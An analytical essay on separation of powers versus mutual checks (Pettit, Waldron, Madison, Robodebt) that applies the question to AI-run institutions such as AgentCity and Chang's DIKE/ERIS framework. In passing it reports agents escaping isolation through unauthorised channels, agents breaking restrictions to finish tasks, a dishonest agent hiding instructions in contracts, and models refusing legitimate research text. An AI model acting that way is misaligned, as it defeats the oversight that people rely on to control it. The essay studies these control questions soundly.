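Madison wanted no branch to go uncontrolled, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the fullest modern account of why that matters. He understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a kind one, so a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans of Pettit's school treat non-domination as the paramount political value. The idea fits Madison's definition of tyranny, which does not require oppression. On this view, whether someone can control the person who holds a power matters more than what kind of power it is.

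Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, treats the separation of powers, checks and balances and the mixed constitution as names for one ideal of dispersing power. Polybius made the mixed constitution famous in the second century BC. He credited Rome's stability to the ability of the consuls, the Senate and the people to obstruct or help one another. These parts resembled monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, and they did not correspond to legislative, executive and judicial functions. Mutual checking is therefore an older ideal than functional purity and makes sense without it, although its age does not show which of them matters more.

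Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, argued that every state needs one supreme authority that nobody else can check. He reasoned that laws are commands, that commands need a commander, and that two commanders may contradict each other. Hobbes agreed, and compared a divided state to a man with other men growing out of his sides. Pettit accepts that a state needs a final authority, but thinks the whole system can be that authority without any single part being it. To illustrate this, he borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and then asks to see the university.

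This refutes the claim that dispersed power is impossible. But a system can be the final authority and still fail to reach a decision, as France's did in 1791. Pettit proposes dispersing power only moderately. Australia, for example, has independent courts, an independent electoral commission and a Senate that the government often does not control, but its prime minister needs the support of the lower house and so can usually pass a programme. Pettit tentatively suggests that this is why Australia has less gridlock and less private lobbying than the United States. Australia's one severe deadlock came in 1975, when the Senate held up the budget and the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, dismissed the prime minister. The Governor-General could also dissolve both chambers, and an election settled the dispute within five weeks.

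Populists object that checks frustrate the will of the people, and ask who elected the judges. Pettit replies that voting is only one way for people to control a government. They can also sue it, protest against it, demand reasons and rely on some officials to watch others. This reply supports some of his proposals better than others. According to a post on OxPol, an Oxford politics blog, Pettit also wants law that resists the will of the majority, which is much more open to dispute than the rule of law or some separation of powers.

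Kavanagh raises a serious objection to the idea that functional lines are only a means of control. If the sole aim were to disperse power, a constitution could assign powers at random. The central bank could try murder cases and the weather service could set income tax, each with a veto over the other. Every power would face a check, but few people would want to live in such a state, because they also care whether the right body makes each decision. Pettit would probably agree, since his list of controls includes the rule of law and a duty to give reasons, and he praises judges who work independently of politics. His ideal of control already contains something like Waldron's stages, at least for courts.

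### Three branches that cannot touch each other

Real governments combine some separation with some checking, so it helps to imagine governments that have only one or the other. Suppose a state has a legislature, an executive and a court, each doing only its own work, with no veto, impeachment, pardon or judicial review. The legislature forbids beekeeping in the capital. An officer finds hives on Anna's roof, a judge hears her defence and fines her, and the officer collects the fine. This process meets all of Waldron's requirements.

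Now suppose the officer locks Anna up without taking her to court. The judge may think this unlawful, but the French revolutionaries would have seen an order to release her as interference with the executive's work. The passive check does not help her, because the officer needs nobody's cooperation to keep her locked up. It would help more against the legislature, which depends on others to enforce its acts. Sealing the branches off from each other is therefore most dangerous when the executive misbehaves, since it controls the police and the soldiers.

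A defender of purity could say that ordering Anna's release is ordinary judging, because the court is only deciding a dispute between her and her jailer. That seems right, but then purity, properly understood, includes an active check, because courts need authority over the officials who punish if judging must come before punishing.

Other failures happen while every branch stays within its function. The legislature might set the penalty for keeping bees at ten years in prison, or the judge might convict an innocent woman after a fair hearing. A believer in purity has no ground for complaint in either case. He could add a second legislative chamber and a court of appeal without involving any branch in another's work. But these are still checks, and their purpose is to catch bad decisions, which has little to do with keeping functions apart.

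### Two councils with a veto each

Suppose instead that the state has a North Council and a South Council, each of which can make rules, enforce them, judge cases and veto anything the other does. The North Council fines Anna for keeping bees, although no rule forbids it. If the South Council reliably cancels such fines, Anna may be safer than in the sealed state, and the councils keep each other in check.

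But her safety depends on whether the South Council cares. It may have no interest in bees, or it may want the North Council to overlook one of its own unfair fines. Persson and colleagues found that requiring two bodies to agree protects voters only while the two bodies' interests conflict, and two councils with identical powers have a lot to trade. In 43 BC Antony, Octavian and Lepidus, who had taken joint control of Rome with authority to make laws and appoint officials, drew up a list of enemies to kill. Plutarch reports that Octavian gave up Cicero, whom Antony wanted dead, while Antony gave up his uncle and Lepidus his brother. Cicero was killed, though the uncle and the brother escaped.

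Even a vigilant South Council would not solve two problems. Anna could not have known beforehand that the North Council disliked bees, and the body that accused her also judged her. A separation of functions would address both by making each council publish its rules before enforcing them and having someone other than the accuser decide the case. The councils might arrive at this separation by themselves if each vetoed every fine that the other imposed without a published rule. But the standard for those vetoes would have to come from something other than the veto power, because a council can just as easily veto a fair fine.

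The Roman consuls are a partial historical example of mutual checking without separate functions. Two consuls held office together for a year with equal authority, and each could block the other's acts. Both could command armies, propose laws and punish disobedience. But by Pettit's account, much else restrained them. Only the popular assemblies could pass a law, citizens could appeal against a magistrate's punishment, and ten tribunes protected ordinary people from officials. The Romans also came to divide the consuls' work. From 366 BC a separate magistrate, the praetor, took over most lawsuits in the city, which a Roman jurist later attributed to the consuls' absences at war.

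The consuls' power to block each other also depended on people respecting it. In 59 BC Marcus Bibulus tried to stop a land law proposed by his fellow consul, Julius Caesar. Caesar's supporters drove Bibulus out of the Forum. He spent most of the year at home, announcing that the omens were bad, and Romans joked that the two consuls were Julius and Caesar.

### Refusing the choice

Kavanagh holds that the separation of powers includes both ideals. She replaces the three exclusive functions with a division of labour, in which the branches have distinct roles even where their work overlaps. Courts and legislatures both make law, for example, but a court usually extends existing law in small steps, while a legislature can start afresh. Checks supplement this division, because anyone who assigns jobs to institutions for their strengths should also guard against their weaknesses.

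She adds that the branches must cooperate by giving each other leeway to do their own jobs and sometimes active support, as when a court interprets a statute in a way that respects the legislature's choices. This is a useful addition, because neither purity nor checking explains how a government made of separate bodies gets anything done. But it does not settle what to do when leeway and checking conflict. In *Liversidge*, the majority could have described their decision as respect for the executive, and Lord Atkin could have described his dissent as a check on it.

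Barber (2001), in *Prelude to the Separation of Powers*, defends several conceptions of the doctrine but finds that they share a core idea, the efficient allocation of functions to institutions, with each task going to the kind of body best suited to it. Functional purity fits this idea easily, because an independent judge is good at deciding disputes and a large elected assembly is good at settling general rules. Checking looks like an exception, because a veto gives a share of lawmaking to someone chosen for a different job.

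Barber (2013) addresses this difficulty in a later article on self-defence mechanisms, which he compares to a shield or a sword that one institution can use against another. He accepts that they seem to give institutions powers they are badly suited to hold, but thinks the separation of powers requires them. This is plausible if allocating jobs well includes protecting the people who do them. This argument justifies vetoing a bill that strips the President of his powers much better than it justifies vetoing a loan for a water pipeline.

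Efficiency also depends on the goal. A state that wants to deport people quickly will allocate tasks differently from one that wants to avoid deporting the wrong people, and Barber's formula is compatible with either allocation. *Libertarian Separation of Powers* argues that structures have no value in themselves and succeed only if they produce goods such as individual liberty, social welfare or democratic government. Waldron could accept this, since he values the stages of governance for the respect they show to the people subject to them. If the paper is right, purity and checking both need an outside justification, and neither can ultimately justify the other.

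Carolan, in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?*, doubts that any single theory is enough. He thinks the full question is why a constitution should give these powers to these people. Theories about functions focus on the powers, and theories about checks on the people. He prefers "loose strategies" to a precise theory, because precision can direct attention to legal categories while power accumulates elsewhere.

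His main example is Hungary, where Orbán's government removed 274 judges by lowering their retirement age and created an office with wide powers over court administration. On paper, judges still did all the judging. The European Commission successfully challenged the lower retirement age as age discrimination, but the government kept its new judges, and the Commission eventually accepted that Hungary had complied. Someone who asked only whether each branch had kept its function would have found little wrong, and might have missed the problem even by counting the checks on paper.

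Carolan proposes that institutions need at least independence from each other and the authority to hold each other to account. By authority he means legal powers that also carry weight in practice. Bibulus had the legal power to block Caesar but could not make anyone respect it. Carolan also thinks rivalry alone isn't enough, because rivals may share an interest in secrecy. He cites the closed meetings in which the European Union's institutions settle the content of legislation. His two conditions help diagnose a failing system, but they leave many questions unanswered. The North and South Councils could meet both and still fine Anna for something that no rule forbids.

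### An answer for each sense of "deeper"

Mutual checking has the better claim to be the deeper ideal when the question is how to maintain a separation of functions. People who run separate stages of government will be tempted to skip a stage if nobody can stop them, and even Waldron's case for separate institutions relies on this. Appeals, elections and a duty to publish reasons can all help restrain them, so the check need not be a veto held by another branch. Checks also depend on strict separation, because judges whom the government can replace at will are unlikely to restrain it for long.

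Neither ideal is conceptually more basic than the other. Polybius described mutual checks without dividing functions, and Hobbes described distinct functions without checks. But the two ideals do depend on each other. A check against encroachment makes sense only if each body's job is already defined, and a rule that a court must decide before anyone is punished means little unless the decision binds the officials who punish.

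The two ideals are justified as answers to different complaints. Anna objects to the ten-year sentence because nobody could stop a bad decision, and to the two councils because they punished her without a rule or an impartial judge. Non-domination can cover both complaints, but only if it includes stages like Waldron's as well as vetoes, so it does not reduce purity to a kind of checking.

The case for functional purity is strongest for keeping the courts separate from the other branches. Waldron's strongest examples of corruption concern judges, and Anna needed an independent judge in both imaginary states. The case for separating the legislature from the executive is much weaker in principle. Australia lets the same people sit in both without obvious harm to anyone's freedom, although it relies on other bodies to watch them. Montesquieu also wanted judging kept apart from both, though he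 gave the executive a share in lawmaking.

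## Strict separation of functions among AI systems

The argument for separating judges from the people who make and enforce rules rests on the interests of the person being judged, so it applies whether the judge is a human or an AI system. An AI-run institution is a public body in which AI systems do most of the rule-writing, deciding or reviewing. Suppose a city runs its housing benefit this way. One system writes detailed rules on who qualifies, another applies them to each claim, and a third hears appeals from tenants whose claims were rejected.

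### What purity would require

Each system would perform only one function. If the rules do not say whether a lodger's rent counts as income, the system that decides claims could not add a rule and would have to send the question back to the rule-writing system. This is slower than letting the deciding system add the rule itself, but the next claimant can read the answer before applying.

Access limits would enforce the boundary by controlling which files each system could read or change and which commands it could run. The rule-writing system could edit the rulebook but not open anyone's claim. The deciding system could read the rulebook and record decisions but not edit the rules. The appeals system would need authority to change a decision, because a ruling the deciding system could ignore would not help the tenant.

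The systems would also need separate instructions (the text an operator gives a system before it starts work) and separate memories (whatever a system carries over from one task to the next). If the city's finance director told all three systems that spending must fall by a tenth, the tenant would lose at each stage for the same unstated reason. This resembles the Soviet practice of officials phoning judges to tell them how to decide, but is less overt. Shared memory is harder to notice than shared instructions. An appeals system that can read the deciding system's private notes may rely on a suspicion that the tenant has never seen and cannot answer.

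The systems have to pass some information to each other, or there would be no rules to apply and no decision to appeal. Under strict separation, they would pass only the published rules and the record of the case, which the tenant can also read.

Separate staff are expensive for a human institution, but the city can cheaply run three copies of the same program. The copies might share the same errors, though, and would resemble the Venetian councils, whose members all came from the same nobility.

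*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) argues for a similar separation among commercial AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Many current systems let one agent plan its work, do it and then evaluate the result, which Ruan calls a "Logic Monopoly". Ruan wants no agent to be able to write its own rules and then act on them unchecked, and thinks better training of individual agents would not be enough, partly because careful agents are slower and cost more, so they lose business to careless ones. If the structure imposes the same precautions on every agent, care is no longer a disadvantage. That is a good argument for common rules that nobody can evade, but a single strong regulator could supply those too, so it does not show that the three functions have to be separate.

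### Access rules compared with parchment barriers

Pennsylvania's constitution was one of Madison's "parchment barriers", because the Assembly had no right to decide lawsuits but its decisions took effect anyway. By contrast, if the rule-writing AI system in the housing office tried to decide a claim, the computer would return an error and the claim would stay as it was.

Ruan and Zhang (2026) base the system of government in *AgentCity* on this difference. AgentCity is designed for an economy of AI agents that belong to many different owners, none of whom can impose rules on the rest. Its laws are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each sensitive operation in a contract first checks who requested it. For example, the agent that assesses bids for work has permission to approve a bid but not to submit one. If it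 tries to submit one, the operation fails and nothing changes. Ruan and Zhang conclude that unconstitutional legislation in AgentCity is "impossible, not merely punishable".

Madison relied on ambition to defend the limits on each branch. Access rules challenge his argument because they work without anyone's ambition and stop a strong branch as easily as a weak one.

But an access rule tests the form of an act, and many abuses take a permitted form. The rule-writing system could stay within its permissions and write that tenants at 14 Mill Street do not qualify. That is a decision about particular people, but the access rule would allow it as an ordinary edit to the rulebook. If the city blocked any rule that contains an address, the system could describe the building by its age, height and number of flats. Somebody still has to judge whether a rule is general, which is the classification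 problem that has troubled formalist judges.

Access rules also cover only the channels their designers know about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, which suggests that separation by design may not hold on its own.

An access rule also cannot make anyone act. It can stop the deciding system from rewriting the rules, but not from leaving a claim unanswered for a year. AgentCity returns to punishment to deal with delay. When several agents have to do the same task so that the software can compare their results, an agent that submits nothing within five minutes loses part of its deposit.

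### Who can change the access rules

An administrator who sets the permissions in the housing office could change them in an afternoon to give the deciding system control over appeals. The new permissions would be as hard for the AI systems to evade as the old ones, so the access rules would enforce whatever the administrator wanted.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider describes how power in online communities drifts to people who know how to run the server, "or those who employ them". He proposes giving the administrator's powers to deterministic software, which always does the same thing under the same conditions. Members would choose those conditions. They might require a referendum before the software bans someone, or let a rotating group of members moderate. Schneider has tried to build such a system and found it hard. Even if it works, someone has to write and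 update the software, so there is still a question of who controls it.

The city could make the access rules impossible to change, but then any mistake in them would be permanent. If a programmer forgot to let the appeals system reopen closed claims, no tenant could ever win an appeal on one. People who draft constitutions face the same choice, and most make amendment possible but difficult.

AgentCity gives the power to change permissions to a group of people called the Override Panel. No AI agent can alter the permissions or the system's basic contracts. The panel needs at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. People with a stake in a participating agent cannot serve, and two thirds of the members can confiscate the deposit of a colleague who misbehaves. The ledger records every change. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost between 67 and 80 per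 cent of the value of the project at stake, which they think makes bribery irrational. The calculation assumes that the briber wants to profit from one project, but someone who gained control of the permissions could also profit from every later one.

The reply is therefore right that a software barrier is only as strong as the control over its permissions. The barrier still has some value, because it narrows what the public has to watch. Madison complained that a legislature could hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure. In AgentCity, a branch would normally need a change to the permissions to take another's powers, and anyone could see that change on the ledger. But strict separation gives nobody outside the panel the authority to reverse it.

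### How AgentCity divides the work

In AgentCity, agents legislate, software executes, and humans adjudicate. Ruan and Zhang chose this division because people can read the contract an agent produces but cannot see the reasoning behind it.

An agent starts the legislative process by proposing how to split a large job into tasks, which requires five sponsors. Another agent, one of four "clerks" with fixed administrative roles, publishes data on past performance. The agents then hold a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent has one vote, whatever its wealth or reputation, and ranks all the options. The vote counts only if at least 60 per cent take part, and the winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. The rankings help expose collusion, since members of a voting bloc tend to submit similar rankings. Another clerk,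 the Codifier, turns the winning proposal into a contract with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard for each task.

Agents then bid for the tasks. The software scores each bid, giving quality a weight of 0.6 and price 0.4. The winning agent does the work, but it must take every economically significant step through the contract. Before anyone assesses the result, the agent submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so that any later change to the log can be detected. The software checks some results exactly, compares the answers of several agents for others, and sends matters of taste or judgement to a human.

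Every agent has a registered human owner, who pays for its misconduct. The Override Panel can fine the owner by taking some of the deposit, lower the agent's reputation, or freeze the agent. Ruan and Zhang expect owners to prevent misconduct by their agents to avoid these losses, and they assume that most owners act in good faith.

AgentCity also limits what each branch can see, much as strict separation would require. The legislating agents see performance data but not the internal workings of a task in progress. Agents carrying out a contract see its terms but not the debate that produced it. The human adjudicators see the activity records and the votes.

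### Where AgentCity mixes functions

Ruan and Zhang write that "no branch can assume the functions of another" and that the human branch cannot initiate legislation. But the human branch makes AgentCity's highest rules, roughly as if the US Supreme Court could amend the Constitution. People write the basic contracts, and the Override Panel can amend them. It also controls the quorum for votes, the weights for scoring bids and the minimum deposits.

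The panel can even change a rule while deciding a case. If the software has frozen an agent, an adjudicator may rewrite the agent's task specification and let it continue. These are powers to enact rules, so they depart further from pure separation than a veto does. Ruan and Zhang have a good reason for some of them, since agents that could set the terms of their own evaluation would probably make it easier. But this reason supports human control, and it would apply even if nobody cared about separating functions.

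After the agents approve a proposal, it must also pass an automatic screening before it takes effect. The software checks the proposal's budget, whether any agent has the necessary abilities, whether the proposal respects the division between branches, and whether its tasks fit together. For high-risk projects, a human adjudicator must also approve the finished contract. This resembles a constitutional court's review of a law before it comes into force, and it gives the judicial branch a veto over legislation.

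Automatic freezes halt execution in the same way. The software compares an agent's output with its last 20 tasks and stops the agent if the difference exceeds two standard deviations. It also stops an agent that uses its tools more than 40 times, or sends more than 120 messages, on one task. Only the Override Panel can let the agent resume. The human branch chooses the thresholds, and a freeze suspends work until a human has judged it, although a defender of pure separation could say that the software is just applying a rule, which is its job.

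Like any power to block action, the freeze can stop good work. Several freezes within 20 minutes shut down a whole project, so an attacker could sabotage a project by provoking a few harmless anomalies. Ruan and Zhang respond by requiring more freezes for agents with better reputations, from three for an agent with no reputation to six for an agent with the highest.

The separation of persons is even weaker, because the agents that vote on a contract later bid to carry it out. An agent good at translation can vote to divide a job so that it contains a lot of translation. AgentCity limits this advantage by capping how much of the work one agent may win, at about 63 per cent when 15 or more agents compete. Under Vile's pure doctrine, an agent would have to choose between voting and bidding.

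AgentCity is thus a partial separation in Vile's sense. Ruan and Zhang's description of each branch as constraining the other two is more accurate than their claim that the branches are isolated.

Ruan and Zhang needed the controls partly because a dishonest Codifier could write a contract that looks faithful to the approved proposal but contains a hidden instruction. They admit that so much trust in one agent conflicts with their aim of removing single points of control. Their automatic checks catch several kinds of tampering, such as a contract that lacks access limits, but miss a hidden instruction inside an otherwise correct operation. They estimate, but have not measured, that human reviewers would find 30 to 50 per cent of these instructions.

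Strict separation cannot fix this, because a dishonest Codifier stays within its own function. Ruan and Zhang's proposed remedies are all checks, such as requiring several independent Codifiers to produce the same code. They concede that the system has no defence if the human adjudicators are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile; the software would then correctly enforce bad contracts.

### An experiment without results

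Ruan and Zhang preregistered a test of AgentCity, publishing their predictions before running it. The agents share a limited pool of resources and must produce goods together without exhausting the pool. In the main experiment, 200 agents play 200 rounds under four arrangements, with ten runs of each.

| Arrangement | What governs the agents |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No rules |
| Emergent | Rules in the agents' written instructions |
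| Structural | Smart contracts for legislation and execution |
| Full | Smart contracts, financial rewards and penalties, and adjudication |

The designers made 15 per cent of the agents adversarial and another 25 per cent self-interested. At round 100 they added 15 hostile agents, five of which voted as a bloc, removed 20 of the most reputable agents and declared that one finished piece of work had failed inspection. A second experiment compared only the first and last arrangements, with populations from 50 to 1,000 agents.

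Ruan and Zhang predict that agents under the full system will complete more than 80 per cent of their projects, and agents without rules fewer than 40 per cent. They also predict that the overhead of governing will grow more slowly than the number of agents. The paper describes the design but gives no results, because the experiments are "currently in progress". An earlier pilot with five agents showed only that the test was feasible.

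The comparison between the second and third arrangements would be the most useful one here, because it contrasts rules that appear only in the agents' instructions with rules that software contracts enforce. Ruan and Zhang expect agents to comply more with the enforced rules. Some of that difference would be guaranteed, since an agent cannot break a rule that the contract makes unbreakable. It would be more informative to learn whether agents find harmful things to do that the contracts allow.

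The experiment would be less informative about strict separation. No arrangement keeps the functions separate while removing the screening and the freezes, so a success could not show whether the separation or the checks caused it. The last step adds financial incentives and adjudication together, so their effects would also be hard to distinguish. Fixed rules replace the human adjudicators, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this makes the adjudication more consistent than real people would be.

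### Chang's three branches for a language model

An earlier proposal, *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025), applies the names of the three branches to a much smaller task, stopping language models from producing harmful language. The language model is the executive, a separate system called DIKE is the legislature, and another called ERIS is the judiciary. The framework keeps the three independent so that correcting the model's behavior does not damage its knowledge, which can happen when developers retrain a single model to handle both.

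DIKE places a text on a scale of seven kinds of behaviour, for example from despair to joy, and checks whether it falls within the acceptable range. If not, DIKE proposes a revision and ERIS argues against it, partly to prevent excessive censorship. They start at a "contentiousness" of 90 per cent and lower it by a sixth each round, stopping after twelve rounds, before it would drop below 10 per cent. If they still disagree, human moderators decide.

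The branch names do not closely match what the components do. System administrators can set the acceptable range, so they do much of the legislating. DIKE, the supposed legislature, applies that range to particular texts and rewrites the ones that fail, so it also acts as a judge and an executive. ERIS argues for the other side, and the human moderator is the closest thing to a judge. Ruan's two papers are similarly loose about adjudication. In the first, it consists of independent verification and a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs on blockchain software, while in AgentCity it is the job of human owners and adjudicators.

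One of Chang's examples shows why DIKE needs an opponent. The original text says that immigrants are "flooding" into a country and "stealing jobs", and that more than 500,000 entered illegally in the past year. The revision keeps the number and drops the insults, but it adds that immigration brings "both challenges and opportunities for all residents", though the original did not mention opportunities. A system allowed to rewrite text to make it acceptable can also change what the text asserts. Montesquieu treated amendment as a power to enact for the same reason.

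Chang's evidence comes from small pilot studies of love letters, because the two commercial models he used refused to process hate speech. On 24 test letters, DIKE was 11.3 percentage points more accurate at classifying tone than GPT-4 was without special preparation. This result supports using a separate system to assess a model's language. For the debate between DIKE and ERIS, Chang describes the procedure and includes some rewritten letters, but does not report how often ERIS corrected a mistake.

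## Mutual checks among AI systems and the people they answer to

The remedies Ruan and Zhang propose for a dishonest agent in AgentCity are all checks, and a check can fail even when the rules provide for it. Whoever holds the check needs the power to stop an act, knowledge of the act in time, and a reason to use the power, and their errors must be independent of the ones they are meant to catch.

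These conditions already matter in ordinary offices. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs have complained that a tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). In January 2026, Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, began a six-state trial that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the trial's records, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*) say show delays, denials of care and reports of harm to patients.

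### Power to stop a rule

In a hypothetical benefits office, AI systems decide 50,000 claims a day, and a faulty rule wrongly denies 1,000 of them. One in ten of those people appeals, and a separate AI system reverses all 100 of their denials. If the appeals system can only reverse denials and can't change the rule, the office wrongly denies another 1,000 people the next day. After a year, the appeals system would have corrected 36,500 denials and left 328,500 in place.

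If the appeals system can suspend the rule after 200 reversals, it does so in two days, after 2,000 denials. If it shares part of the fault and reverses only 20 wrongful denials a day, it needs ten days, and the office denies 10,000 people in the meantime.

| Invented case | Reversals a day | Rule stops after | People wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals system can reverse single decisions only | 100 | Never | 1,000 more each day |
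| It can suspend the rule after 200 reversals | 100 | 2 days | 2,000 |
| It can suspend the rule but shares the fault | 20 | 10 days | 10,000 |

The power to suspend a rule makes the appeals system what Kelsen called a negative legislator, but it protects only future claimants. In the second case, 200 people have won their appeals by the time the system suspends the rule, and the other 1,800 have received nothing because they did not appeal. To help them, the office would have to reopen every denial under the rule, which is easy if its software records which rule it applied to each claim.

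Australia's Robodebt scheme resembled the first case. Until 2019 the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings, would appear to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight of the claim. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), an interview with the law professor Terry Carney, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people.

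Carney sat on the tribunal that heard the appeals, and in March 2017 he ruled that the method was unlawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal refused in 431 cases to accept that debts calculated this way were accurate. The department kept using the method. It did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar ones, and so avoided the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme listed the tribunal among the checks and balances that might have ended the scheme "but did not or could not".

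The commission recommended that the tribunal publish social security decisions that could affect policy, and that officials have a system for identifying the important ones. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges every agency whose decisions can go to the tribunal to learn from the results. These measures are weaker than a power to suspend, because an agency that wants to keep the money can learn that its rule is faulty and keep applying it.

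### Learning of the fault in time

The number of people whom the faulty rule harms before it stops depends on how many of them appeal and how often they win:

people wrongly denied = reversals needed ÷ (share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed)

In the second case this is 200 ÷ (0.1 × 1), or 2,000. In the third it is 200 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 10,000. The size of the office doesn't affect these results, because a rule that denies more people each day also produces more appeals each day.

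An appeal rate of one in ten is realistic for some programmes. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private insurers that provide Medicare to about 33 million people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in 2024, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. In Robodebt, Carney estimates that only five in every 10,000 false debts reached the tribunal. At that rate, the invented office would receive one appeal every two days. It would need 400 days to reach 200 reversals, and would have denied 400,000 people by then.

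The formula assumes that the appeals system decides each appeal on the day of the denial. If an appeal takes 30 days, the office denies another 30,000 people while it waits for the first 200 results, so the total rises from 2,000 to 32,000. The delay makes the office's speed matter, because a system that decides twice as many claims does twice as much harm in the same 30 days.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) worry about this on a larger scale in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They argue that AI systems could act so quickly and in such close coordination that courts would have no chance to stop an unlawful government action. The people harmed could then only seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to obtain against the federal government and may be worth little. LawAI's copy of the article adds that early court orders against government policies have already become harder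 to secure.

Late remedies work less well for some acts than for others. The benefits office can later pay a wrongly denied claim, but a tenant who has lost his flat in the meantime may not get it back. In a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagined a case where repayment is impossible. An American military AI detects an intrusion into the electrical grid and disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes. An officer hears of it a minute later, and congressional leaders learn of it that day, after the president. A compulsory delay before any irreversible act would give a court or a commander time to object, which is reasonable before an eviction but much harder to accept during a cyberattack.

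An office can also look for faults without waiting for appeals. Suppose the invented office denies 10,000 claims a day, including the 1,000 wrongful ones. A reviewer who examined 500 denials at random would find about 50 mistakes on the first day. Random checks matter most where people rarely complain. Carney describes welfare recipients as among the most vulnerable and stigmatised people in Australia.

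Somebody also has to read the results of these checks. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. She told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, so the obstacle was probably organisation more than workload. If software sorted decisions by the rule at fault, officials could no longer blame the volume of decisions for missing such a ruling.

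### A reason to use the power

Madison relied on office-holders' ambition to make them use their checks. An AI appeals system has no comparable motive unless its designers build one in, so whether it objects to a decision depends on its training and instructions. Whoever controls those largely decides whether the check works, so the official who must cut spending should not also buy and instruct the appeals system. Madison also argued that officials in one branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, which suggests letting a court or tribunal choose the appeals system and giving it its own budget.

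The designers of an AI system that reviews appeals would also need a sensible measure of success. If they reward it for agreeing with the first decision, it will find few mistakes, and if they reward it for reversals, it will find too many. A better test would compare its decisions with those that experienced people reached separately on a random sample of appeals.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that AI could also remove a check that nobody designed, which is that a president's orders pass through officials who may resist them. Those officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president, and have their own moral commitments. They predict that, unless the law requires otherwise, the government will get AI staff that are optimised for obedience and will not leak or report abuses. Many scandals, such as the My Lai massacre and the abuse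 of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, became public because someone inside spoke up.

Rozenshtein argues that presidential control of the executive branch has always been incomplete, regardless of the law, because one president cannot know what nearly three million employees are doing. An AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could compare every memo with his likely preferences and supply an "opinion" for him on questions he had never considered. Rozenshtein made this argument eight months before *Slaughter* increased the President's legal control over agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

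Resistance by officials is an unreliable safeguard, and it can obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the present bureaucracy is not especially efficient and that a more capable executive would have benefits. Robodebt is a mixed example of such resistance. Carney's criticism alarmed public servants, and in 2018 one department asked outside solicitors for advice. Their draft said the method was impermissible, but the department never had it finalised or acted on it. In Carney's account, senior officials and politicians suppressed the concerns of middle-ranking staff. Still, those concerns left records that the royal commission could later use, and perfectly obedient software might not have raised any concerns.

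Today's AI agents are not perfectly obedient, as METR showed when it found agents using an unauthorised channel. But an agent that breaks its restrictions to finish a task does not provide the protection that an official does by refusing an unlawful order. Rozenshtein mentions a more direct substitute, "law-following AI" with legal limits built into the model, but admits that researchers must still work out how to teach a model what following the law means. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without access to outside sources. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. Access to the statutes would probably help, but refusing an order on legal grounds requires more accurate knowledge of the law than this.

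Claimants have the strongest reason to object. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether citizens should be able to sue for damages when the government violates their rights through AI, and whether legal AI tools could help them sue. In the invented office, a tool that raised the appeal rate from one in ten to one in five would stop the faulty rule after one day and 1,000 denials.

### Reports to Congress and orders from courts

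O'Keefe and colleagues pose their remedies as research questions, including whether the executive's AI could report abuses to Congress automatically, send live updates to chosen committees, or answer subpoenas without an official's approval. In a less ambitious version, a separate AI would audit the executive's systems without revealing secrets. These systems would replace some of what whistleblowers provide, but they would not make Congress act, and a committee controlled by the president's party may ignore what it receives. Rozenshtein points out that a president could also veto a law requiring such reports. Congress has more leverage when it pays for the systems, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far it may attach conditions to that money.

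They ask whether AI could comply automatically with judges' orders. In the benefits office, the software would stop using a rule as soon as a judge ordered it to, and no manager could disregard the ruling as Robodebt's managers did. This is easiest when an order names a particular rule. If a judge required the office to treat claimants fairly, the software would have to interpret the order, and a narrow interpretation could defeat its purpose. Automatic compliance would also put a mistaken order into effect before a higher court could review it, so the office would need a quick way to ask for a pause. Whoever controls the system's settings might also be able to switch off compliance, a weakness that access rules share.

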